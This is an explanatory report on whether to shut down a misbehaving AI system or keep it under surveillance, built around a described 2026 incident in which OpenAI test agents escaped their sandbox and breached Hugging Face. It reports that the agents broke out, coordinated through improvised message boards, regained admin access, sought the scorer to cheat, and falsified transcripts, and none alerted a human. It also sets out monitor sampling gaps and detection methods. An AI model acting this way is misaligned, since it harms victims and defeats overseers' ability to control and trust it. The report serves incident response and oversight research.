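# Shutting down a misbehaving AI system or keeping it running under surveillance

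## What are the two choices, and who faces them?

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system does something that the people responsible for it did not intend, they can shut it down or keep it running under surveillance. Shutdown, also called deactivation, means ending the system's running processes. Under surveillance, people or software record where the system runs and what it does, and stand ready to intervene. Shutdown normally limits the harm sooner, but it can destroy information about how the system works, what it was doing and where its copies are. People can keep collecting that information if they leave the system running under surveillance, though this gives it more time to do damage.

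Companies already face this choice. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security holes, the models escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

### What is running when a system "runs"

*Beyond Zero* (2026), a paper on company computer security, gives the example of an internal agent named SalesGenie. An agent is a model connected to software tools so that it can act over many steps. SalesGenie has permission to read sales reports, but it tries to query a highly sensitive strategic planning document in Google Drive. Someone has to decide what to do about SalesGenie, and the name could refer to at least four things.

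The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. They are stored in a file and, while the model is in use, in the memory of one or more servers. Many agents can use one set of weights at the same time, so the copy SalesGenie uses may also be used by agents that have done nothing wrong.

Engineers call the ordinary software around the model a harness. It sends text to the model and reads the reply. If the reply contains an instruction to search Drive or run a program, the harness carries it out with whatever accounts and passwords it holds. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that the agents in its tests worked in containers (walled-off parts of a server) with tools such as a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer.

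The model also needs context, which includes its instructions, the user's request, the documents it has opened, the steps so far and perhaps notes from earlier work. A run is one agent's work on one task, from start to end. A transcript is the record of a run, including the instructions, the actions, the results and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers. The transcript doesn't include volatile state, which is information that exists only while the system runs, such as memory contents and open connections.

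SalesGenie may also have affected other machines by copying a file, sending an email or scheduling a job for next week. OpenAI's agents installed a script on Hugging Face's servers that fetched a file of new commands every five seconds. The script was an ordinary program, so ending the model's processes at OpenAI would not by itself have stopped it.

This is why *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a paper on hidden implants in agents, warns responders against assuming that replacing the model ends an incident. Its list of things to preserve for investigators includes not only the weights but also startup prompts, plugins, tool definitions, memory databases and stored summaries. If a planted note in SalesGenie's memory file caused its odd query, a different model reading the same note may well make the same query.

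### From watching to deletion

Between leaving SalesGenie alone and erasing its model lies a range of responses, here in rough order of severity.

| Response | What it means for SalesGenie | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Watch only | Record its queries and reasoning, change nothing | Everything, including its access |
| Restrict tools | Take away Drive search, leave the sales reports | A run with fewer means |
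| Revoke credentials | Cancel the passwords and tokens it logs in with | The run, plus any credentials that nobody knows about |
| Isolate | Cut it off from networks, accounts or tools | A live process with fewer routes out, or none |
| Pause | Freeze the process | Its state, ready to resume |
| End one run | Stop this process | Saved logs, the weights, other runs of the same model |
| End all runs | Stop every process that uses the model | Saved logs and the weights |
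| Withdraw the model | Lock the weights away so that nobody can start a new run | The weights, in restricted storage |
| Delete the weights | Erase every copy | Saved logs, and whatever the agent did to other machines |

Security researchers have described the milder options in some detail. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, separates monitoring (detecting a suspicious action) from containment (limiting its effect). Its containment measures include light ones such as downgrading an agent's authority, pausing its calls to outside services and passing the matter to a human. For a suspected compromise, *SoK* (2026), a survey of how attackers can get at agents, recommends revoking credentials, blocking outgoing traffic, freezing queues of pending work and taking a snapshot of the agent's sandbox. A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's full state at one moment, which investigators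 can examine or resume. The same survey's checklist includes a kill switch as one of several actions.

The term "kill switch" is imprecise. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, the software company MuleSoft has a product of that name that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account. Large AI systems run across many computers, so according to Axios there is no single plug to pull.

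"Shutdown" can mean ending one run, ending all runs or withdrawing the model. OpenAI stopped the active runs of ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation, around July 20, and reported that it had shut down all work with the whole family of internal research models by July 23. Either is a defensible date for the shutdown. OpenAI then moved the weights into restricted storage, which withdraws them from use without deleting them.

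"Surveillance" is just as broad a term, because a responder can keep records in any of the first four rows of the table. Watching SalesGenie while its Drive access still works carries very different risks from watching it on a sealed machine with no valid passwords. A pause is neither shutdown nor surveillance, because the frozen process keeps its state but does no harm and shows no behaviour. The order of the table is not strict either, since revoking a shared credential can disrupt far more work than ending one run. In OpenAI's research environment, for example, many workloads shared the same credentials for Artifactory, the internal store from which agents fetched software packages.

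### Where it is, and what it is doing

Surveillance of location means tracking the machines, accounts and credentials that a system and its copies use to run or act. For SalesGenie, those would be the server hosting the process, the account it uses, the tokens it holds and any other process it has started. Surveillance of activity means recording the files the system opens, the commands it issues, the messages it sends and, where the watcher has access to it, its chain of thought.

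The ability to observe an AI system doesn't always come with the ability to shut it down. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, Hugging Face described a log of more than 17,000 recorded events but said it still did not know which model had produced them. OpenAI had the opposite problem. It ran the models on its own infrastructure, but on July 29, six days after reporting that the family had been shut down, it found and stopped one more little-used checkpoint (a saved version of the weights).

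The two kinds of surveillance also inform different decisions. Tracking a system's location helps a responder judge whether a shutdown would be complete, since they can't end a process they haven't found. Monitoring its activity helps them judge how urgent a shutdown is.

### Three deciders

How much of the range is open to a responder depends on who the responder is.

A developer that runs its own model has nearly all the options, because it holds the weights and transcripts and controls the machines the processes run on. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders terminated six groups of containers that the models had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had been using as a message board, and removed 22 administrator accounts. But a developer can't see into the outside systems its model reaches. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to find out whether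 the break-in had affected OpenAI's data, and didn't find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until July 20. A developer may also hold transcripts that it hasn't read. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to monitor chains of thought would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in.

Developers in this position lean toward different choices. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. According to Axios, Anthropic has focused more on testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage than on automatic shutdown. Control is more limited when other parties are involved. A company that rents a model from a developer controls its agent's tools and credentials but cannot withdraw the model, and a developer that has published its model's weights cannot recall them.

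An outside organisation whose systems an agent has entered can see traffic and any traces the agent leaves within reach, which can be detailed. Hugging Face reported recovering about 17,600 actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox the agent had used, in a later timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). It still had to infer the motive, because it had neither the weights nor the developer's transcripts. It believes the agent was trying to steal the answers to its test. To stop the intrusion, Hugging Face closed the two flaws that had let the agent in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced credentials. Such measures shut an agent out of one company's systems but don't stop it running elsewhere. Surveillance is a worse option for an outside organisation than for a developer, because it means leaving an intruder among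 live systems and customers' data while seeing only part of what it does.

A government may face a harder case, in which copies of a system are on machines that nobody has mapped. No government has yet had to deal with this, so the evidence comes from simulated crises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, a research organisation, in which current and former US officials and policy analysts advised an imaginary president. In the scenario, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later investigators trace it to uncontrolled AI agents that are spreading through computer systems worldwide. Participants noted that the government could see little of the AI's behaviour unless the owners of affected networks supplied the information. They wanted a plan to identify compromised systems, track them and shut them down,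 and judged that the United States had no such plan. The same participants also wanted to capture versions of the model and study them. Because the scenario was invented, it can show what experienced people would ask for but not whether any of it would work.

Governments' existing tools are blunt. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sets out a scale of responses, from closer monitoring and targeted isolation, through splitting up networks and denying computing power, to shutting down critical infrastructure such as electricity. Even at that extreme, he allows responders to contain the system rather than destroy it immediately, provided that they neutralise it before relaxing the containment. Two members of the US Congress introduced a more precise measure, the AI Kill Switch Act, on July 23. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it would require large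 developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on a government order. This would cover models on a developer's own servers but do little about copies elsewhere.

### Loss of control

Gruetzemacher intends his scale for "loss of control", a term that people use loosely. He takes his definition from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio. By its definition, people have lost control when nobody can direct or restrain a general-purpose AI system (or several of them) any longer, and they could win that control back only at enormous expense or not at all. The report distinguishes this from present-day systems whose outputs conflict with what developers or users intended. It says loss of control would require the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability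 harmfully, and a deployment that offers the opportunity. In February 2026, it judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but at levels too low for loss of control.

That judgement predates the Hugging Face break-in, but the break-in still does not meet the definition. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have known what the agents were doing outside between July 8, when they reached the internet, and the alert of July 19, so the first half of the definition arguably held for a while. The second half did not hold, because once responders understood the problem, they stopped the test and then the model family within days. The main consequences OpenAI reports for itself were rebuilt servers, replaced credentials and suspended research.

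Most incidents so far fall short in the same way or by more. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control as a failure that has not yet fully materialised. For events that fall short, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports a scale from earlier work: "deviation" where harm is slight and easy to interrupt, "bounded" loss of control where it is severe but still easy to interrupt, and "strict" loss of control where it is severe and hard to interrupt. The July incident probably falls between deviation and bounded loss of control.

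Some sources set a lower bar for loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires only that there be "no clear path to regaining control". An interviewee in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) says loss of control is already under way, as a gradual erosion of human oversight. The strict definition is more useful to a responder because it depends on whether people can still stop the system. But Huang and colleagues point out that loss of control is fully observable only after the fact, so during an incident the surest way to find out whether people can regain control is to try.

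### The case on each side

One reason to shut down a misbehaving AI system is that responders seldom know what it will do next, and it may act quickly. OpenAI's agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. The weights and saved logs also survive a shutdown, so responders can do much of the studying afterward.

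Responders may want to keep the system running because the process they can see may be their only lead to hidden copies, stolen credentials and planted programs. If a shutdown misses some of these, or the system resists it, responders lose that lead while the danger remains. The same weights may also misbehave again if nobody has learned why they did so the first time. If responders can isolate the system well enough, watching it for a few more hours may do very little harm.

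## What information is lost when a running AI system is switched off?

Shutting down a misbehaving AI system destroys some information, which is the assumption behind the case for keeping it running. But a good deal of the information is already on disk, and whether the rest survives depends mostly on what the operator was recording beforehand. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is an unusually good test because, after the agents had stopped or lost their access, three parties tried to work out what the agents had done. The three were OpenAI, Hugging Face, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control.

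### What survives, item by item

Suppose SalesGenie's owners end every process behind it, an hour after it tried to open the strategy document.

The weights survive a shutdown, but people may not be able to use them. After the break-in, OpenAI encrypted the weights of the internal research model behind most of the attack and barred its researchers from using them. When Wijk and colleagues arrived, nobody could question the model.

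SalesGenie's harness and original instructions survive as ordinary files. But an agent can pick up further instructions during a run, and the operator's files won't include these. For example, OpenAI had told its agents to break into a target program through one specified flaw. The agents then improvised a message board where they sent one another requests and assignments, and they may have treated some of these as instructions too.

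A transcript survives shutdown if the harness saves it outside the agent's own machine during the run. Investigators can use it to rebuild most of the model's context. In a run that lasts for days, the harness has to condense or drop older steps because the model can't take in everything at once, so investigators can rebuild the context only if the transcript includes the condensed versions. The servers also hold intermediate results that the model has computed from the text. These are lost at shutdown, but engineers can closely reproduce them from the same weights and text.

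Memory files are easier to lose. If SalesGenie keeps notes on its container's disk, they are deleted with the container, and many systems delete containers automatically when a run ends. Some of OpenAI's agents lost recent work when their containers reset, and seem to have started copying notes to the message board as a backup.

Shutting down the agent's machine ends any background programs running on it. The transcript shows the command that launched a program but may not show anything the program did afterward. For example, Wijk and colleagues traced one message to a script that an agent had probably written, but they did not find the point at which the script sent it. Shutdown also closes open connections immediately. According to OpenAI, its agents sent some requests through short-lived tunnels. A network log may show that a tunnel existed but not what went through it.

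Messages between agents survive a shutdown if they are stored on a machine that the shutdown doesn't touch. OpenAI's agents wrote theirs as directory names in Artifactory, the shared package store, so ending the agents left the messages in place. On July 6, OpenAI switched to a blank Artifactory server, which did not contain the messages. OpenAI reports that its responders had preserved the old server's storage the day before, which kept the messages available to investigators.

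Traces on outside systems survive a shutdown at the developer, but other people control them. The agents kept stolen credentials and attack files in an account on a platform that OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI's responders set up a process to preserve the publicly accessible files there before removing them. Agents also leave traces on ordinary computers. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* lists session histories, tool-call logs, prompts and generated scripts that investigators can use to reconstruct an intrusion.

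### Three kinds of loss

A shutdown destroys volatile state, including running programs and unsaved notes. Responders also lose the chance to observe what the system would have done next and, possibly, evidence that would lead them to copies they haven't found yet.

The July data give a rough idea of how much information is lost with volatile state. When one of OpenAI's containers reset, the most recent part of the agent's transcript disappeared and the agent returned to an earlier state. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 3 to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the message board disappeared this way. A single abrupt shutdown would probably lose no larger a share if logging were as good as OpenAI's, but the lost part would be the most recent, which responders may care about most.

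The attack itself provides an example of lost future behaviour. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment. By early that morning, all eleven agents that the investigators' analysis ranked as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed the runs, because the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline, but they didn't examine the final steps of the runs to confirm it. Nobody can now say how those agents would have tried to pass off their cheating at the end of their tasks, or whether it would have worked. But the stoppage probably spared Hugging Face some damage, because the attack slackened afterwards, a day before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

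A developer can start new runs from the same weights, and OpenAI has since built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. But a new run does not continue the old one. The July attack grew out of tens of thousands of agents running in parallel and several days of accumulated messages, and recreating those conditions would be difficult and risky.

A system's contacts with other machines matter most when it has copied itself or left working tools behind. While the system runs, each new contact can lead responders to something they hadn't found. After a shutdown, they have only the contacts that somebody logged. No one has reported that OpenAI's agents copied any weights. But according to OpenAI, on July 19 agents running a different internal model found key material and code from the earlier activity in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access.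 Shutting down the agents that left this material would not have removed it. Responders can find some leftovers without the agent running. For example, the command-fetching script on Hugging Face's servers would presumably have shown up in Hugging Face's own logs.

How serious each loss is depends on who is deciding.

| | Developer | Outside organisation | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile state | Small if the harness saves every step; larger if notes and scripts exist only in the container | Limited to its own machines, where rebuilding a server erases whatever was in memory | Depends on whether the owners of affected networks copy memory before they switch machines off |
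| Future behaviour | Partly replaceable, because it can start new runs | Gone, because it has no copy to run | Gone unless someone has captured a copy |
| Trail to other copies | Good inside its own systems, poor beyond them | The addresses and accounts the intruder used, while those stay active | Potentially the worst loss, since one visible copy may be the only lead |

The government column is conjecture, though it fits what the participants in RAND's simulated crisis asked for.

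### An investigation after the runs had ended

What Wijk and colleagues learned is evidence of how much information survives a shutdown, because they arrived weeks afterward. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each set of data. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it.

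By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, all with the raw chain of thought. Many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They also had 1.2 million entries from the main message board, most of them fragments of files. The whole collection came to more than 70,000 messages and files.

The investigators' understanding changed a great deal between visits. On the first visit they had about 80 transcripts and part of the message board, and concluded that they could be confident of very little. By the second they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they tried to match messages to the agents that had written them, most of the writers seemed to be missing, and OpenAI's own check estimated that the set contained about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit OpenAI searched for every agent that had touched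 the board. The investigators learned only then that PHASEONE, a word that appeared throughout the messages, was the name of an agent and not a stage in some project. The agents had been off for weeks by this time, and the investigators had been held back by seeing only part of the existing records.

They ran several experiments to test how reliable those records were. To check whether any agents were missing entirely, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the source of each. They found the exact action behind 93, a likely or certain author for six more, and nothing for one. They concluded that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured slightly over 90% of it.

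The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock, for instance by running a command that prints the date. When they hid known times and predicted them from the rest, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. They also had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol search all the transcripts twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour.

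Hugging Face had inferred that the agent was trying to steal the solutions to its test. Wijk and colleagues had AI models classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their transcripts for joining the attack during its busiest hour. Of the 100 agents, 97 showed interest in the scorer, the program that would mark their work, and 89 showed interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When the classifier picked one main reason per agent, it classified about 60% as seeking information about the scorer and about 30% as seeking solutions or transcripts.

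That makes sense because the agents had already worked out how to generate the secret strings that would prove success, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI used no such check. The investigators didn't inspect the classifications closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Even so, the stored reasoning gave the investigators evidence about a question that Hugging Face could only answer by inference. It also showed that agents often recognised the attack as outside their task, but that only between three and six considered alerting a human and none did.

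OpenAI learned more without keeping the July agents running, by reviewing its stored records of millions of runs from training and testing. It found that agents had learned to use improvised channels in rare cases during training, and that probing of infrastructure had increased over one of the training runs behind the research model. OpenAI also found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

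The investigators' data had gaps. Some agents had communicated through other channels. An unknown share of transcripts broke off early, and messages turned up from agents whose recorded runs had already ended. The investigators saw only one transcript from before July 6, and they had none of the attack on OpenAI's own systems after July 13, which was outside the agreed scope. In some cases they ran out of time. For example, they discovered an experiment on the scorer too late to follow it to its end. Few of these gaps were related to shutdown. The exceptions are the unfinished runs of July 12 and the fact that the investigators could not question the research model, because OpenAI had decided to lock up its weights.

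### The same attack from the victim's side

Hugging Face had much less information. It published its technical timeline on July 27, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, called the timeline extremely detailed. Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 actions, which fall into about 6,280 clusters. The first cluster was at 02:28 UTC on July 9 and the last at 14:14 UTC on July 13.

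The agents didn't enter Hugging Face's production systems until July 11, so its own logs can't account for the first two days. The agents' actions on those days came from a code sandbox that another company's customer had rented and that the agents had taken over as a launchpad. In a summary quoted by Schneier on Security, Hugging Face says it retrieved some of the agents' logs from the launchpad while intervening to stop the intrusion, then matched them against logs from its own data-processing machines and programming interface. The attack's apparent length depended on which logs were used. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected its wording to distinguish about four and a half days of recovered activity from about two and a half days inside its infrastructure.

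The agents had split up and encrypted many of the programs and data they sent. Hugging Face deciphered most of these with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines. It had first tried commercial models for the log analysis, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the material looked like an attack. Hugging Face says that using GLM-5.2 let it do in hours what would usually take days.

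On July 16 Hugging Face couldn't tell which model the intruder was running on, and wrongly thought it was either a hosted model with its safeguards broken or an unrestricted open-weight one. According to SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, OpenAI identified the intruder on July 21. The two companies had traced it by comparing stored evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files it had preserved from the Organization 1 account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in its own response. Hugging Face also couldn't tell how many agents were involved. Its summary refers throughout to "the agent", whereas Wijk and colleagues counted about 700 in the attack.

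Watching for longer would have shown Hugging Face more actions, and perhaps more stolen credentials, but it probably wouldn't have revealed which model was involved or how many agents there were, because OpenAI held that information. Hugging Face could easily have lost the logs from the sandbox used as a launchpad. If the hosting company had deleted the sandbox before anyone copied them, the reconstruction would have had to rely on Hugging Face's own records, which begin partway through the incident.

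### Records that survive and still mislead

Some of the surviving transcripts were inaccurate. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts they evaluated, about 7%, so that the recorded action or its result differed from what had happened. Every case they found was a small and obvious test. In the reasoning they examined, the purpose was always to fool the automated scorer, never a human.

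OpenAI disagrees, saying that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The investigators' transcripts may have differed from those logs, but neither report explains the discrepancy. The investigators give a count and describe examples from transcripts that OpenAI gave them, so a responder should assume that agents can alter at least some kinds of record.

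The 7% is probably an underestimate. An earlier sweep for deception had missed the falsified entries, and a later sweep specifically for tampering still overlooked cases that the investigators knew about. They can't rule out that some agent falsified its record without leaving a trace, although they argue that an agent progressing from crude tests to that level of skill would have left some intermediate attempts behind. The investigators were helped by the agents' chain of thought, which the agents did not seem interested in disguising and where they often discussed the tampering. An agent that set out to deceive human investigators might not discuss it there.

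A genuine record can also mislead. One agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and described it blandly, as if it were routine testing. Wijk and colleagues had so much text to review that they relied on summaries by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Its summary of this episode did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. The investigators caught GPT-5.6 Sol making a number of errors and could not rule out that it had lied to them.

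None of this is a strong reason to keep a system running, because someone watching live through the same logging system would see the same false entry, only sooner. A second record that the agent doesn't control is more useful. For example, Hugging Face could check the launchpad's logs against its own, and a developer can compare a transcript with records from its network equipment.

### Good records and poor ones

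For a developer with records like OpenAI's, the argument that a shutdown loses information is weak. Investigators used stored data to establish most of the sequence of events, and they also found substantial evidence about motive and part of the explanation in training. Much of this information existed during the attack, but nobody had read it. Leaving the agents running would have added to the records, which already took three people with AI help three visits to get through.

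The July case may make record-keeping look more reliable than it usually is. These were test runs on the developer's own machines, with saved chains of thought, and the agents made little effort to hide from people. The argument for waiting is stronger when fewer of those conditions hold. If SalesGenie's harness saves no transcript and its container disappears with the process, the process's memory and open connections may be the only evidence of what it did. Similarly, an investigator who has just found an unknown agent on a stranger's server would lose both the evidence and the lead by shutting it down. An hour is often enough to copy what is there, and waiting that long is a much smaller step than leaving the system at work.

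Good records are least useful for learning about copies outside the logged environment. A developer's transcripts may show that an agent sent a file to another machine, but not what has happened on that machine since. If responders have reason to think that a copy is running there, they lose a source of information about it when they shut down the only process still in contact with it, even if they have saved everything else.

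## What can surveillance of a running system show, and how reliable is it?

Responders can observe a running system's next actions and current contacts, which saved records can't show. This helps only if the people and software monitoring the system notice important events as they happen, and developers' own tests of how often they do have had mixed results.

### The case for watching

Continued surveillance can help SalesGenie's owners work out its aim. One query for the strategy document could be a mistake, the effect of a planted note or the start of a search for secrets. If SalesGenie then tries to get the same document through another account, a mistake becomes much less likely. Some attacks look harmless until someone sees many steps together. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company document of that name, Anthropic caught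 several attacks on its customers only by looking across many requests over time.

People can often learn a system's aim after stopping it, too, if someone saved its chain of thought. The same commentary describes an agent at Anthropic that deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it had no logging or monitoring for that agent. A transcript would probably have settled the question without anyone keeping the agent running.

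Responders who want to learn a system's methods have a stronger reason to keep watching it, because they may not be able to reproduce the behaviour later. In its April 2026 risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes an exercise in which it trained a model to put bugs into code, but only under conditions that its auditors were unlikely to recreate. The audit missed the behaviour, but the software that monitors Anthropic's working agents detected it. Responders who shut such a model down and tested it later might conclude that nothing was wrong with it, unless they had a transcript of the bad session.

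Rare behaviour is also hard to reproduce because a few reruns may miss it by chance. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one challenge 122 times on several models with internet access, and in ten of those runs the agents acted against real targets. At that rate, someone who restarts a stopped agent ten times has about a 57% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

The weakness that a system exploits usually remains after the system is shut down. Anthropic traced the deleted jobs to leftover instructions that caused the agent to start helper agents without permission checks, and instructions like these stay on disk after a shutdown. Continued surveillance could reveal weaknesses that the system has not yet used, but only if responders let it try them. Surveillance has the clearest advantage over shutdown in finding accomplices and copies, because a running system may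 still make new contacts.

A period of operation without a major incident can also help persuade outsiders that a system is safe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe, but said METR would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic says it is less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have no clear path to a major incident, so a second or third occurrence may lead it to assign staff to investigate. Logs from a stopped system can also be persuasive, as they were in July when OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stored evidence.

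### Finding where a system runs

To track where SalesGenie is running, its owners first list every process, the machine it runs on, who started it and which model it calls. If SalesGenie uses a model hosted by a developer, it sends a request to the developer's servers at each step, so the developer can find other runs on the same account even if it can't see the customer's machines. The developer can't find a copy of the weights on somebody else's hardware this way, because that copy sends no requests to its servers.

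A responder can also trace a system through its credentials. When SalesGenie logs in to Drive, Drive can record the account, time and network address, and the responder can then search for the same credential at other addresses. Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists two controls that should make this easier: privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject even valid credentials from outside approved network locations. This tracking works poorly when many agents share one credential, because the service records them all as the same account.

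Network records show which machines exchanged data and how much. They are well suited to catching the theft of model weights, which can take up several terabytes for a large model. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, which makes copying the weights slower and easier to notice. At 100 megabits per second, for example, copying one terabyte takes about 22 hours. Traffic volume would not reveal the theft of a password, because a password contains so little data.

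A stranger may not be able to identify the agent's owner from any of these records. In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) propose that agents carry a persistent identifier when they deal with critical infrastructure. A power company, for example, could verify the identifier cryptographically and log the agent's activity under it. This would help most with agents whose operators follow the rules. An intruder using a stolen account would presumably not present an identifier, but if the power company required one, its absence would be a reason to look more closely.

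### Tracking across other people's systems

Suppose SalesGenie starts working from a server at a hosting company and contacts a third company from there. SalesGenie's owners can see traffic to the host. The host can see whether a customer's server is behaving oddly, and the third company sees an address that belongs to the host. To follow SalesGenie, a responder needs records from all three, and each company decides what to log, how long to keep it and whether to share it.

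Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that attackers already spread their steps over several models and vendors. In one case, intruders into Mexican government and water-utility systems used both OpenAI's models and Claude, so neither developer's records are likely to cover the whole operation. They also expect attacking agents to vary their behaviour more than conventional malicious software does, and to blend in with the legitimate agents on a network. They propose an exchange where developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators would pool what each sees, but acknowledge that defenders currently know almost nothing about what attacking agents' activity typically looks like.

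Volunteers have had some success finding signs of agent activity without access to anyone's logs. The Axios article *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes a search that began after Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki as a message board. An independent researcher gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look elsewhere for the same odd names and repeated phrases. His group of volunteers says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class.

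Most of those finds consist of a handful of posts, and much of the work hasn't been independently confirmed. The volunteers could read what the agents had written but mostly couldn't tell which company was running them, so they wouldn't have known whom to ask for a shutdown. It's also not clear that keeping the agents running would have helped, because the volunteers worked from posts that stay on a website after the agent that wrote them stops running.

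### Decoy servers

Researchers can also look for AI agents by running a honeypot, a decoy server that its owners leave vulnerable so that they can record who attacks it and how. Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* is designed to pick out attackers that run on language models. Its decoys include hidden instructions and questions in the text they send back to an attacker. An ordinary attack script can't interpret these and carries on, but an AI agent may respond to them. A human attacker might respond too, so Palisade also measures the delay. In its trials, AI agents often answered in under about 1.5 seconds, and people usually took noticeably longer.

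Palisade counts an attacker that responds to the hidden text as a potential AI agent, and as a confirmed one if its timing also fits that of an AI. At its latest count, Palisade had logged 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed ones. That is less than one potential agent per million interactions, about the same rate as in the first three months, when it logged about 7.6 million interactions and 7 potential agents.

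These numbers are a poor guide to the present, because Palisade's chart ends in December 2025, before the more capable models of 2026. A decoy also attracts only agents that look for weak servers. OpenAI's agents went to Hugging Face to get information about their own test, so they would probably have passed by a random decoy. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want operators of existing honeypots to start collecting data on agents, and governments to pay for research into better designs. Until that happens, nobody has a good estimate of how many agents are attacking systems on the open internet.

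### Reading what a system does

Developers usually track a running system's activity in stages. The harness logs each step. A second AI model, called a monitor, reads some of the logs, often including the chain of thought, and flags anything suspicious. Other software removes common false alarms, and people read some of the remaining flags.

Most of this monitoring is offline, meaning that the monitor reads about an action after the agent has taken it. Anthropic therefore describes it as a defence against "the threats that we can recover from". Offline monitoring might be enough while SalesGenie is drafting reports on a sealed machine, but not if SalesGenie could email the strategy document to a competitor, because nobody can reverse that.

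People can check actions before they run, but they do it badly when nearly every action is harmless. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually see a command before it runs unless they have already approved that type of command. In its February report, Anthropic judges this check weak, probably because users so rarely see anything malicious that they stop being careful. Most users also approve code changes and simple commands automatically.

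Running systems produce far more material than people can read. In February, Anthropic's monitor flagged about 10,000 items a week, while a researcher read summaries and about 20 full transcripts. By April, staff were reviewing about 50 runs a week. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents has covered tens of millions of runs and flags misbehaviour within 30 minutes, according to AiNews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*. In the monitor's first five months, about 1,000 conversations raised moderate alerts that needed human review, and none reached the most serious level, according to the news site Entre Líneas.

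AiNews also says OpenAI's monitor caught every incident employees had reported. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since employees are most likely to report obvious cases.

Monitors also leave much of a system's activity unread. In April, the Anthropic monitor that reads both prompts and replies sampled 25% of consequential actions from the most common agent harnesses, which covered most prompts from those harnesses because each run has many actions. For other internal traffic with signs of tool use, the sample was 0.2%. If the sampling is random, this monitor has only about an 18% chance of reading any part of a 100-exchange run in that traffic. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all fell in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic has since expanded its offline monitoring to most other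 internal use of its frontier agents, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

### How often monitors catch an attack

To measure detection, developers give a monitor transcripts that contain a known attack and count how many it flags. Anthropic published results from such tests in February and April 2026.

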